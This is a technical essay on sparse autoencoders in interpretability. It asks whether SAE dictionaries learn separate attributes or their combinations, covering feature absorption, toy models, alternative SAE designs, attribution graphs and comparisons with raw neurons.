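Sparsity favours attributes over pairs when more than two values of each attribute are active at once. Suppose *k* colours and *k* shapes are active and a pair latent fires whenever both of its parts are present. Then *k*² pair latents fire, compared with 2*k* attribute latents. The counts are equal at *k* = 2, but at *k* = 3 nine pair latents fire, compared with six attribute latents. If each attribute has nine possible values, the attribute dictionary is also much smaller, with 18 latents instead of 81. An SAE tuned for a low L0 should then learn attributes. The network might still use the 81 pairs because a later computation needs them, in which case the SAE would make the opposite mistake.

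This reversal holds for L0 but not for L1. For *k* = 3, the nine pair latents can each have an activation of √2/3, for a total of 4.24, which is still below the attribute latents' total of 6. However, the right activation for each pair latent now depends on *k*. An encoder that computes each latent from a single weighted sum cannot adjust for this when *k* varies between inputs, so the SAE may not be able to achieve the lower L1.

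The number of possible values also matters. Two colours and two shapes are a special case, with four attribute values and four pairs. Three of each give six values and nine pairs, and a hundred of each give 200 values and 10,000 pairs. With a hundred of each, if all combinations are equally common, each colour appears in one picture out of a hundred and each pair in one out of 10,000. A dictionary of 1,000 latents then has room for every attribute value but for at most a tenth of the pairs.

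In real data, some combinations are usually more common than others. If a dictionary already has latents for the attributes, adding one for a pair that occurs with frequency *p* lowers the average L1 by (2 − √2)*p*, or about 0.59*p*. The reduction is 0.029 for a pair that makes up 5% of the pictures, but only 0.00006 for one that makes up 0.01%. A dictionary of limited size will therefore tend to contain common pairs, and the SAE has to represent rare ones by combining latents for their parts or for similar pairs.

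A mixed dictionary like this causes a problem called feature absorption. Suppose it contains "red", "square" and "red square". The sparsest way to reconstruct a red square is to activate "red square" alone, so the "red" latent ends up firing for every red thing except squares. Switching off "red" then fails to remove the colour from red squares. In feature splitting, the general latent disappears, and only specific ones such as "red square" and "red circle" remain. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from language: a "starts with S" latent that fails to fire on "short", and a mathematics latent that splits into algebra, geometry and other subjects. It cites work by Chanin and colleagues that found absorption in hundreds of SAEs trained on language models.

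Jin and colleagues also prove that both L1 and TopK favour absorption when reconstruction is equally good. Under L1, moving a share α of the red in a red square from the "red" latent to the "square" latent lowers the "red" activation to 1 − α. The "square" activation rises to √(1 + α²), because that latent now carries all of square and a share α of red. The sum of the two activations, which L1 penalises, falls from 2 at α = 0 to 1.62 at α = ½ and 1.41 at α = 1. Because the penalty falls steadily as α increases, ordinary gradient training can gradually turn an attribute latent into a pair latent.

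### A toy network with known features

Demian Till raised the concern that the L1 penalty makes SAEs learn common combinations of features instead of the features themselves. Checking this in a language model requires knowing its true features, so in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) trained a small network whose features they knew. Its input was four numbers, two for each of two attributes, and for each attribute exactly one number was above zero. They trained the network to compress the four numbers into two hidden ones and then reconstruct the original four.

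In terms of the running example, the network learned the two-number code, with red opposite blue and square opposite circle. Anders and colleagues were surprised, because each feature was present in half of the inputs and such networks normally use superposition only for sparse features. They then trained SAEs on the two hidden numbers, varying the learning rate and the strength of the L1 penalty.

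In the first experiment, both active features always had the same magnitude, so a picture could be strongly red and strongly square or weakly red and weakly square. Anders and colleagues trained five SAEs at one setting. All five learned pairs, and only one found any true features. They recognised that this is weak evidence of a failure. With equal magnitudes, every activation vector lies on one of the two diagonals of the plane, so the horizontal and vertical directions that the experimenters had in mind play no special role in the SAE's training data.

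In the second, more informative experiment, the two magnitudes varied independently, each uniformly between 0 and 1, so the activation vectors filled the whole square around the origin. The SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly than before. A few SAEs trained with a high learning rate and a weak penalty learned the attributes, but other runs with the same settings learned pairs and reached a lower loss.

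The L1 penalty explains this. If red has magnitude *a* and square has magnitude *b*, the attribute latents have a total activation of *a* + *b*, which averages 1. The pair latents lie along the diagonals, so they split the same vector differently. The red-square latent has activation (*a* + *b*)/√2, and a second latent has activation |*a* − *b*|/√2. The second is red-circle if red is stronger and blue-square if square is stronger. Their sum is √2 times the larger of *a* and *b*, which itself averages 2/3, so the total averages 0.94. Both dictionaries now need two active latents for almost every picture, but the L1 penalty is still about 6% lower for pairs. Variance doesn't explain why the SAEs learned pairs, because a uniformly filled square has the same variance in every direction.

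This result depends on the opposed directions, though. Suppose instead that red, blue, square and circle had four directions at right angles, and consider a picture with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2. A pair latent adds colour and shape in equal amounts, and any second pair latent would add some blue or some circle that nothing could cancel. Four pair latents therefore could not reconstruct the picture, so a dictionary of four latents would learn the attributes. Eight latents would leave room for both pairs and attributes. The red-square latent could carry the magnitude that red and square share, and an attribute latent could carry the rest, which would reduce the average L1 from 1 with attributes alone to 0.80. An encoder with one ReLU per latent can only approximate that division, but the calculation gives a reason to expect more pairs in larger dictionaries.

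Anders and colleagues next trained SAEs on data in which 75% of the inputs contained only one of the four features. More of the best SAEs then found true features, but many still did not, and no learning rate or penalty strength worked reliably. The objective is very unlikely to be the cause, because it favors attributes on this data. A single attribute with magnitude *a* has an L1 of *a* with attribute latents and √2*a* with pair latents, which must combine two diagonals to produce it. The average L1 over all inputs is 0.63 for attributes and 0.77 for pairs, assuming that the network still stores the features in opposed directions. By the same arithmetic, attributes have the lower average L1 once single features make up more than about 22% of the inputs. The SAEs that learned pairs at 75% had apparently become stuck in a poor solution, which can easily happen in two dimensions because the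 latents have little room to move.

Till had proposed penalizing the absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions to keep them close to right angles. Anders and colleagues tried the penalty with and without the absolute value, and neither version helped. In the two-number code, the four pair directions are the four attribute directions rotated by 45 degrees, so the angles between them are the same, and no penalty on angles can distinguish the two dictionaries. The absolute-value version sometimes made things worse when two latents ended up pointing in the same direction, because separating them would have meant passing through positions where the penalty was higher.

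Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the true features as the number of values per attribute grows and each pair becomes rare. They left open what happens when two particular values nearly always occur together. By the frequency argument above, such a pair would keep its own latent in a dictionary of any size.

### Latents that break into parts

The experimenters knew the toy network's attributes in advance, but for language models the evidence comes from comparing SAEs of different sizes. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the expected result with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE has six latents, one for each colour and shape, and a large one has nine, including one for "blue square". Wattenberg and Viégas had predicted that sparsity would produce such combinations even if the features were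 independent.

To test the idea, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the eighth layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. They also used two existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Their first method, stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already had, and should replace an old latent instead of being added.

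Some latents in the larger SAEs were new, such as one for the phrase "make sure", so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Others overlapped with latents in the smaller SAEs, and swapping them in reduced the average number of active latents. Ordinary splitting explains some of these swaps, but some latents in the larger SAE each closely resembled several in the smaller one. Composition predicts this pattern, since a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

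The second method trains one SAE on the decoder directions of another. Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" with 2,304 latents to reconstruct the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE, using about four latents per direction. The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. It split a latent for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

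Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions by giving GPT-4o-mini, a language model, descriptions of a latent's parts and asking it to pick the original latent from five candidates. It was right for 73% of a random sample of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary small SAEs so closely that the nearest small-SAE directions could replace them with little loss.

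These results make it unlikely that a larger dictionary gets steadily closer to a list of indivisible features, but they are weaker evidence about which features GPT-2 uses. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45% might be noise or specific to Einstein, as an interaction component is specific to a pair. If a later layer uses that remainder, the model has an Einstein feature that a list of parts leaves out. The meta-SAE is also a sparse dictionary, so it is biased toward common combinations in the same way as the SAE it decomposes.

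Researchers have also found groups of latents that fire together and seem to work compositionally, mainly where the features form a hierarchy. An SAE can evidently learn some structures as wholes and others as parts, but it is unclear how these groups relate to the model's own encoding.

### Combinations missing from the training data

A dictionary of pairs should do worst on a combination it never saw in training. Suppose four attribute directions are at right angles, and the training pictures include red squares, blue squares and blue circles but no red circles. An SAE could then reconstruct every training picture with three pair latents. A red circle equals a red square minus a blue square plus a blue circle, but latents cannot take negative values, so the best reconstruction is half a red square plus half a blue circle. This contains equal amounts of red, blue, square and circle, so the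 picture's colour and shape are both lost. A dictionary of attributes could reconstruct the red circle by adding red and circle.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of failure on artificial data. They generated sparse feature values, compressed them linearly into fewer dimensions, and left certain combinations out of the training set. For example, features 1 and 2 might occur together in training, as might 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 would occur together only in the test set. The task was to tell whether feature 1 exceeded a threshold. A method that had learned to rely on feature 2 in place of feature 1 would fail the test.

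An SAE can fail because its dictionary contains the wrong directions or because its encoder computes the wrong activations for a good dictionary. The encoder computes activations in one step, whereas an older algorithm called FISTA searches for the best sparse activations separately for each input. Like basis pursuit, such a search can work with far fewer dimensions than a linear readout. For a million features with 100 active at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that the search needs about 920 dimensions and a linear readout about 20,000. Many transformers have around 4,000.

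They distinguished between the two explanations by swapping one component at a time. With the true dictionary, FISTA predicted the label for new combinations with about 97% accuracy, even with 10,000 features, so the problem is solvable. When they kept the SAE's dictionary and replaced only its encoder with FISTA, recovery barely improved. The SAE's directions differed so much from the true ones that no method of choosing activations could compensate.

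More training data did not bring the SAEs level with a classical method either, at least in the amounts Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried in a setting with 100 features, 10 of them active, and 47 dimensions. The classical method, which learns its dictionary with FISTA, needed only about 1,000 examples to raise its correlation with the true features from about 0.5 to 0.98. But its correlation fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features. Learning a good dictionary at the scale of a language model therefore remains unsolved, even when the true features are sparse and combine by addition.

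The paper's main results don't establish that the wrong directions were pairs. They measure how far the learned directions are from the true ones, and a direction can be wrong without being the sum of two features. The results on real models are also limited. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, the classical method averaged 95.8%, a linear probe on the raw activations 95.6% and a TopK SAE 94.6%. These tests used the same kinds of text as the training data, because no public natural-language benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts from training.

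### Other ways of training the dictionary

Several newer designs try to prevent splitting and absorption by changing the SAE. Matryoshka SAEs, developed by Bussmann and colleagues, order the latents and require the first few to rebuild the activations on their own, then a larger group, and so on up to the whole dictionary. A small first group has too few latents to represent 10,000 pairs, so it has to learn something more general, such as the 200 colours and shapes. With only two colours and two shapes, a small group no longer favours attributes over pairs, because either dictionary needs just four latents.

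In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) arrange latents in a tree where a child latent can fire only if its parent fires. This rules out absorption between the two, because "red" must be active whenever a "red square" latent below it is. They argue that this condition alone does not produce a sensible hierarchy. In one of their examples, a latent for words such as "today" and "morning" had a supposed child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The child met the condition only because the parent also fired weakly on those words. They therefore also train the upper levels to reconstruct the activations on their own, so that a parent's direction has to contribute to what its children represent.

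A tree suits kinds and subkinds better than it suits attributes. "Red square" belongs equally under "red" and "square", but each latent in a Tree SAE has only one parent. If that parent is "red", nothing stops the "red square" latent from absorbing "square".

The method of Jin and colleagues instead compares activations across a batch of inputs. For two latents with similar decoder directions, it takes the square root of each latent's summed squared activations over the batch and adds the two roots to get a penalty. Suppose ten pictures contain something red, and one of them also contains a square. With separate latents for red and square, the penalty is √10 + 1, or 4.16. If a red-square latent absorbs red in that one picture, the penalty is √9 + √2, or 4.41. The new penalty is therefore lower for separate latents, while the L1 penalty is lower for absorption (10.41, compared with 11). The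 new penalty is guaranteed to favour separate latents only if the general feature appears often enough without the specific one. Jin and colleagues found that this condition held for 88% of 4,555 cases of absorption.

They weight this penalty by the squared cosine similarity of the two directions, so that it does not affect unrelated latents. If the four attributes have directions at right angles, attribute latents incur no penalty, but two pair latents that share a colour or a shape have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and are penalised. In the two-number code, the directions within each dictionary are all either at right angles or opposite to each other, so the penalty is zero for both dictionaries. The method then fails to favour attributes for the same reason that Till's did.

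Jin and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on the twelfth layer of Gemma 2 2B. Matryoshka SAEs had the least splitting and absorption but reconstructed the activations less well. Among the designs that preserved reconstruction quality, the one with the new penalty had the lowest rates of both. Cao and colleagues tested dictionaries of about 24,000 latents on GPT-2 Small. Their Tree SAEs roughly matched the Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption and reconstructed the activations better, but had more latents that never fire.

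Both groups also report a composition score, the average similarity between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbour's. Cao and colleagues found that Tree and Matryoshka SAEs both scored much lower than a TopK SAE, with Matryoshka slightly ahead. Jin and colleagues' own method scored lowest in their experiments. The score is a rather indirect measure of whether latents are pairs. It cannot distinguish the two dictionaries for the two-number code, and for four directions at right angles the attribute dictionary always scores lower, whatever the next layer reads. Jin and colleagues' penalty also pushes neighbouring directions apart during training, so they partly optimised for a low score.

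Tests that intervene on the model are more relevant. Jin and colleagues used a benchmark called RAVEL, which checks whether changing certain latents alters one attribute, such as a city's continent, without disturbing others. Their SAEs did about as well as the ordinary ones they started from, so making the directions less similar didn't clearly help control attributes separately. Their method beat most of the alternatives and came close to Matryoshka on two other tests, in which an analyst removes a misleading correlation or changes the output of one chosen classifier. Such results can show that a dictionary is useful for a particular intervention, but none of the training objectives includes anything about later layers. All of these designs would therefore treat the two networks with identical activations in the same way, and a dictionary that suits the network that reads attributes would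 be wrong for the one that reads pairs. Only a method that uses some downstream information could distinguish the two networks.

The most direct way to get attributes is to specify them. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders as unconstrained feature models for semantic composition*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) listed concepts for an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, including hair colours, eye colours, poses, objects and places. They gave each concept its own block of ten numbers, which is the same in every prompt that contains the concept and zero in all others. They trained a linear decoder to rebuild the generator's internal representations of about 1,500 prompts from these blocks. The method needs no sparsity penalty, because the list already determines which blocks are active.

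To test new combinations, El Harzli and colleagues left some pairs of concepts out of the dictionary's training data. In one set of scenes, no character had both blond hair and blue eyes. They then took prompts for brown-haired, blue-eyed characters in those scenes, swapped the hair-colour block and passed the rebuilt representation to the generator. The hair changed to blond in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, although some edits also altered other parts of the picture. They caution that hair colour may be an easy case. Unlike a reconstruction score, this experiment tests how the dictionary's directions affect later computation, and it shows that the generator can use a hair-colour direction in combinations left out of training. The experiment cannot reveal whether the generator also has features for particular pairs, such as blond hair with blue eyes, because the dictionary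 has no directions for them.

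## How attributions to downstream features can separate colour from shape

An analyst can distinguish two networks with identical activations at one layer by measuring each active latent's attribution to a downstream feature, meaning a feature in a later layer that depends on the layer under study. The attribution is the latent's contribution to that feature, which equals its activation times its linear effect on the feature. If the "red square" and "red circle" latents contribute the same amount to a downstream feature, and the "blue square" and "blue circle" latents both contribute the same smaller amount, the feature apparently responds to colour.

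### Building an attribution graph

Attributions are easiest to calculate if every effect between latents is linear. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to arrange this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words or parts of words, and keeps one activation vector for each. Every layer has two blocks that add their outputs to these vectors. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Each vector is therefore a running total, called the residual stream.

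Contributions to the residual stream are easy to follow because the stream is a running total, but they are hard to trace through the MLPs. An MLP passes its input through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the effect of red on its output can depend on everything else in the picture. SAEs before and after the MLP would leave this step unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replace the MLPs with transcoders, which are sparse models trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Each transcoder latent reads the residual stream through its encoder weights and, if active, adds its decoder direction to the stream. They use cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one.

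When ten million latents replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test texts. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the reconstruction errors, the differences between the true MLP outputs and the transcoders' versions. They also freeze the attention pattern and the normalisation denominators at their values in the original model. The attention pattern determines how much each token takes from each of the others, and the denominators are used to rescale the residual stream. On that prompt, the corrected model has exactly the same activations and output as the original.

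With these quantities held constant, a latent's pre-activation (the weighted sum it computes before its threshold) depends linearly on the activations of earlier latents. The edge from a source latent *s* to a later target *t* is

*A*_{s→t} = *a*_s *w*_{s→t}

where *a*_s is the activation of the source and *w*_{s→t} is the virtual weight. In the simplest case, the virtual weight is the dot product of the source's decoder direction and the target's encoder weights. If attention carries the information from one token to another, the weight also includes the linear transformations that attention applies on the way. The target's pre-activation is the sum of all its incoming edges, plus a bias if it has one.

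For example, the red latent in the two-number code has the decoder direction (1, 0) and an activation of 1 when the picture contains a red square. A later latent with encoder weights (1, 0) then receives an edge of 1 from the red latent and an edge of 0 from the square latent, whose decoder direction is (0, 1).

Earlier methods either switched off each latent in turn, which is slow, or estimated its effect from gradients. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, explain that one backward pass through the frozen model gives the exact direct effects of all earlier nodes on a target. Their open-source library does this for models with up to 14 billion parameters. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also applies the method to a version of Gemma 3 that accepts pictures.

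These attributions are exact only in a narrow sense. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) derives the linear formula for TopK transcoders assuming that the same latents stay active. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the direct effects leave out any influence a latent has on the attention patterns, which matters most when a picture contains several objects. The corrected model might also reach the right activations by different steps from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by switching off latents in the original model and measuring the change in later ones. Across 20 prompts, the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences the graphs predicted. This is good evidence that the edges usually reflect real effects in the original model, but many individual edges could still be wrong.

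The nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible outputs and the reconstruction errors. Error nodes have edges to later nodes but no incoming edges, because nothing in the graph explains the errors. If a transcoder fails to reconstruct part of the information about a red square, a later feature that reads colour may get much of its input from an unlabelled error node. The largest transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model.

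Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so analysts prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. They then keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, and the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses thresholds of 80% for nodes and 95% for edges. Ameisen and colleagues describe their thresholds as arbitrary, so a missing edge in a pruned graph is weak evidence that a latent does not affect a downstream feature.

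### Recovering "red" from "red square" and "red circle"

Suppose the dictionary has learned latents for colour-shape pairs, although later layers read colour and shape separately. Some defenders of sparse dictionaries argue that this does little harm, because everything red in the example is either a red square or a red circle. The attributions of those two latents should therefore together show what a "red" latent's attribution would have shown.

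For a downstream feature that reads the layer linearly, this argument is correct. Let **e** be the feature's encoder weights, and suppose that each picture activates exactly one pair latent, which reconstructs the activation vector **x**_ij without error. The attribution of that latent is then *A*_ij = **e** · **x**_ij. Splitting the activation vector into its mean, colour part, shape part and interaction component gives

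*A*_ij = **e** · mean + **e** · colour_i + **e** · shape_j + **e** · **p**_ij

Now average the attributions of "red square" and "red circle". The two shape parts cancel, because they are deviations from the mean, and so do the two interaction components. This leaves

½(*A*_RS + *A*_RC) = **e** · mean + **e** · colour_R

Subtracting the average of all four attributions removes the first term and leaves **e** · colour_R, the effect of red on the downstream feature. Applying the same steps to "red square" and "blue square" gives the effect of square. The proof assumes, among other things, that **e** is the same for all four pictures. This assumption may fail when the analyst freezes attention and normalisation separately for each picture.

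We can check this on the two-number code with a downstream feature whose weights are (½, ½). The red-square latent has activation √2 and direction (1, 1)/√2, so its attribution is 1. The red-circle latent has the same activation and the direction (1, −1)/√2, so its attribution is 0. Their average is ½, the same attribution that a separate red latent with activation 1 and direction (1, 0) would have. We have to average the two attributions instead of adding them because a picture with one object activates only one of the two latents.

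This method recovers the effect of red only relative to the other colours, which is slightly less information than a red latent could provide. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023), a study of how vision-language models combine concepts, makes the general point that the parts for an attribute's values sum to zero, so each has a meaning only relative to the others. Suppose red and blue have separate directions. Red adds 1 to one downstream feature and blue has no effect on it, while blue subtracts 1 from another feature and red has no effect on that one. For both features, the effect of red is ½ and the effect of blue is −½. The raw attributions, listed with the two red objects first, still differ. They are 1, 1, 0 and 0 for the first feature and 0, 0, −1 and −1 for the second. But part of this difference can end up in the dictionary's constant offset, where the analyst may not look for it.

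Apart from this, converting attributions to effects loses no information. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* (Trager, Achille and colleagues, 2024) proves that the split into a mean, separate effects for each attribute, and interactions exists and is unique for any number of attributes. With two colours and two shapes, four attributions become one mean, one colour effect, one shape effect and one interaction. With four of each, 16 attributions become one mean, three independent colour effects, three shape effects and nine interactions. An analyst who looked only at average effects would therefore ignore the interactions, which are one of the four numbers in the first case and nine of the 16 in the second.

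The interaction term in the formula is **e** · **p**_ij, so it depends on the downstream feature's vector **e** as well as on the layer's interaction component **p**_ij. Even a large interaction component has no effect on the feature if it is at right angles to **e**. Trager and colleagues prove a version of this for a network's final step, which compares the activation vector with a vector for each possible output. Colour and shape make separate contributions to the odds of one output against another exactly when the interaction component is at right angles to the difference between the two output vectors. A layer may therefore have an interaction component for red squares that doesn't affect the odds of the word "red" against the word "blue".

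If **e** · **p**_ij is not zero, red contributes different amounts to the downstream feature in squares and in circles. The average attribution of the red latents can still be computed, but it no longer describes red's contribution in any particular picture.

### Telling three downstream features apart

A colour reader, a threshold detector and a pair reader show how these effects distinguish the possible cases. The colour reader has weights (1, 0) on the two-number code, so its pre-activations are 1 for both red pictures and −1 for both blue ones. The threshold detector has weights (½, ½) and a bias of 1, so its pre-activations are 2 for a red square, 1 for a red circle, 1 for a blue square and 0 for a blue circle. It outputs the amount by which its pre-activation exceeds 1.5, or 0 otherwise, so only a red square gives a nonzero output, of 0.5. The pair reader is one layer further on and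 reads the detector's output with a weight of 1. For comparison, the example also includes a shape reader with weights (0, 1).

The table gives the effects of red and square, calculated as above, and the interaction contrast (red square minus red circle minus blue square plus blue circle). Biases shift all four values equally, so they don't affect these three quantities.

| Downstream feature | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle | Effect of red | Effect of square | Interaction contrast |
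|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour reader, pre-activation | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape reader, pre-activation | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold detector, pre-activation | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Threshold detector, output | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Pair reader, pre-activation | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The colour reader has a colour effect and nothing else. The threshold detector has equal effects of colour and shape, and its contrast is zero before the threshold, so the two attributes simply add up. Yet its output is conjunctive, meaning that it requires both red and square. Either one alone brings the pre-activation to 1, which is below the threshold, and the two together bring it to 2. If the threshold were 0.5, the same pre-activations would produce a detector for anything red or square. An analyst therefore needs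 the threshold as well as the attributions to know what the detector does. (The transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* pass on the whole pre-activation once it exceeds the threshold, so the output would be 2 instead of 0.5, but it would still be zero for the other three pictures.)

The pair reader's pre-activation already has a contrast of 0.5, which the purely additive two-number code could not produce. A non-zero contrast in a linear reader's pre-activation is therefore evidence that the layer it reads has an interaction component and that the reader uses it.

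The threshold detector's output and the pair reader's pre-activation are identical. An analyst who checked only which pictures activate each feature would label both "red square". But the network combines colour and shape at the detector, while the pair reader uses a combination that already exists.

This difference matters when removing the influence of red. Removing the colour part from the two-number code reduces the detector's pre-activation for a red square from 2 to 1.5, so the detector no longer fires. Removing the colour part from the layer that the pair reader reads lowers the pair reader's pre-activation for a red square from 0.5 to 0.375 and raises it for a blue square from 0 to 0.125. Half of the difference in pre-activation between red and blue squares remains, because it comes from the interaction component.

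A threshold cannot produce every kind of combination. Ameisen and colleagues describe a parallelogram constraint, a general form of the argument that no later neuron can select only red squares and blue circles from a semi-local code. In their example from addition, a latent for "the sum is 5" that fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also have to fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network therefore needs an intermediate step. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found latents that fire when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which play the same role as the threshold detector for red squares.

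After this intermediate step, a downstream feature can select a mixed set by adding the outputs of several detectors. Suppose it receives 0.5 from a red-square detector and 0.5 from a blue-circle detector. Its pre-activation is then 0.5 for the red square and the blue circle, and 0 for the red circle and the blue square. The effects of red and square are both zero, and the contrast is 1. Averaging "red square" and "red circle" makes colour appear to have no influence on this feature, but changing the colour of any of the four pictures switches it on or off. The recovery argument is still correct about the average effect of red, but here we also need the contrast to see how colour affects the feature.

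### What a graph for one prompt leaves out

An attribution graph normally covers one prompt, and a single red square is not enough to fill in the table. With a dictionary of pairs, the picture activates only the red-square latent, which has an attribution of 1 to both the colour reader and the shape reader. The two edges are identical, so the graph cannot show which downstream feature reads colour.

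A graph for a red circle would separate colour from shape, because the colour reader's pre-activation stays at 1 while the shape reader's falls to −1. With a blue square as well, the analyst can calculate both effects if the contrast is zero, but checking whether it is zero also requires the blue circle. A dictionary of attributes would make it easier to separate colour from shape, since even the graph for one red square would have an edge from "red" to the colour reader and another from "square" to the shape reader.

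Making all four graphs in the usual way is still not enough, because they contain only active latents. The colour reader is inactive in the two blue pictures, so it would be missing from their graphs. The threshold detector would appear only in the graph for the red square, where an analyst could easily mistake it for a pair reader. To see that its inputs add together, the analyst has to calculate its pre-activations for the other three pictures separately.

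Ameisen and colleagues recognise that inactive latents can be important and let analysts add them to a graph. They suggest comparing pairs of prompts and including latents that are active in either. They used this method to study how a model processes familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, and invented ones, such as Michael Batkin. The equivalent for colours and shapes is to collect every latent that fires for any of the four pictures and calculate its pre-activation for all four.

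One can also examine virtual weights directly, without prompts. The weights from the four pair latents to the colour reader are about 0.71, 0.71, −0.71 and −0.71, which is already the right pattern. In a real network, however, millions of latents share the residual stream, and Ameisen and colleagues found large virtual weights between latents that never fired together in their data. Most of these weights probably have no effect on the network's behaviour. Ameisen et al. filter them out by multiplying each weight by the source latent's average activation, counting only the inputs on which the target is also active.

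This filter can make an additive feature look as if it reads pairs. Before filtering, the four pair latents have attributions of 1, 0, 0 and −1 to the threshold detector, so the contrast is zero. The detector fires only for red squares, which make up a quarter of the pictures. After filtering, the attributions are 0.25, 0, 0 and 0, so the contrast is 0.25. The filter removes the negative attribution of "blue circle" because that latent helps keep the detector off and so never fires with it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a closely related filter handles inhibition poorly. Their filters are useful for finding connections to investigate, but an analyst should calculate the contrast from the unfiltered values.

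### Would raw neurons do equally well?

The recovery argument shows that we can still discover that later layers read colour when a dictionary's features represent pairs. Critics of single-layer methods accept this but deny that it supports SAEs, because the same argument would work for the network's raw neurons.

The argument begins with the claim that neurons describe a layer at least as well as any dictionary. Bushnaq points out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the network's standard basis (its individual neurons, or the entries of its activation vectors) gives perfect reconstruction. Every feature that is a direction in activation space is also a combination of these entries. An SAE nearly always has some reconstruction error.

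The critics claim that downstream information can reveal colour and shape from the neurons too. The rotated two-number code confirms this. Its first neuron is √2 for a red square, −√2 for a blue circle and zero for the other two objects. Its second is −√2 for a red circle, √2 for a blue square and zero for the other two. The colour reader's weights on these neurons are 0.71 and −0.71, so the total attribution is 1 for both red objects and −1 for both blue ones, as with the dictionary of pairs. Any description that reconstructs the layer perfectly will give the same totals, because the total is always **e** · **x**, however one divides **x** into parts.

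The critics also assume that raw neurons are not a satisfactory decomposition, since otherwise there would be little reason to train SAEs. If the recovery argument works equally well for satisfactory and unsatisfactory descriptions, it can't be what makes a description satisfactory.

Their last premise is that this recovery, which averages over shapes to find the effect of red and over colours to find the effect of square, amounts to constructing a new set of directions. In their view, the whole purpose of a decomposition is to piece together the network's features from its downstream computations. An analyst who needs the later layers to do this has therefore conceded that decomposing one layer did not find the model's features.

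Recent work has weakened the assumption that neurons are unsatisfactory. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B on sentences where the model must choose a singular or plural verb. They kept the units with the highest attributions, replaced all the others with their average activations, and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb remained. Keeping about 200 MLP neurons preserved nearly all of it, and replacing only those neurons removed nearly all of it. The sets of neurons were as small as the sets of SAE latents that did equally well.

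Previous comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, directly after its nonlinear function, which made the necessary sets of neurons about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap with SAEs by using a more accurate attribution method that, like attribution graphs, holds the nonlinear parts of the network constant.

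Ameisen and colleagues, however, found that transcoder latents did much better than neurons on two automated measures of interpretability, even after they set weak neuron activations to zero. The two results are compatible, because Arora and colleagues measured how few units are needed to account for a behaviour, while Ameisen and colleagues measured how easily a language model can describe what a unit responds to. Arora and colleagues' results therefore support the critics' claim that attribution works on neurons, but weaken the assumption that neurons are a poor basis for explaining a network. If neurons are good enough, there is less reason to train an SAE. Finding a small set of neurons also doesn't show whether the network uses attributes or pairs. The rotated code has only two neurons, and each responds to pairs even though the downstream features read colour and shape.

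One defender of sparse dictionaries argues that even wrongly grouped latents make it easier to tell which concepts are present than raw neurons do. The same defender doubts that SAEs capture everything a network represents in a readable form, but argues that if they did, some mistakes about structure would be worth tolerating.

A stronger version of the reply seems wrong. It holds that a network doesn't use human concepts, so whether it has a "red square" feature or separate "red" and "square" features is only a question of how to translate its activations into human terms. But the colour reader has a contrast of zero and the pair reader has a contrast of 0.5, whatever people call the latents. The two readers also behave differently when someone removes the colour part from the layer they read, so the choice between attributes and pairs affects what an intervention will do.

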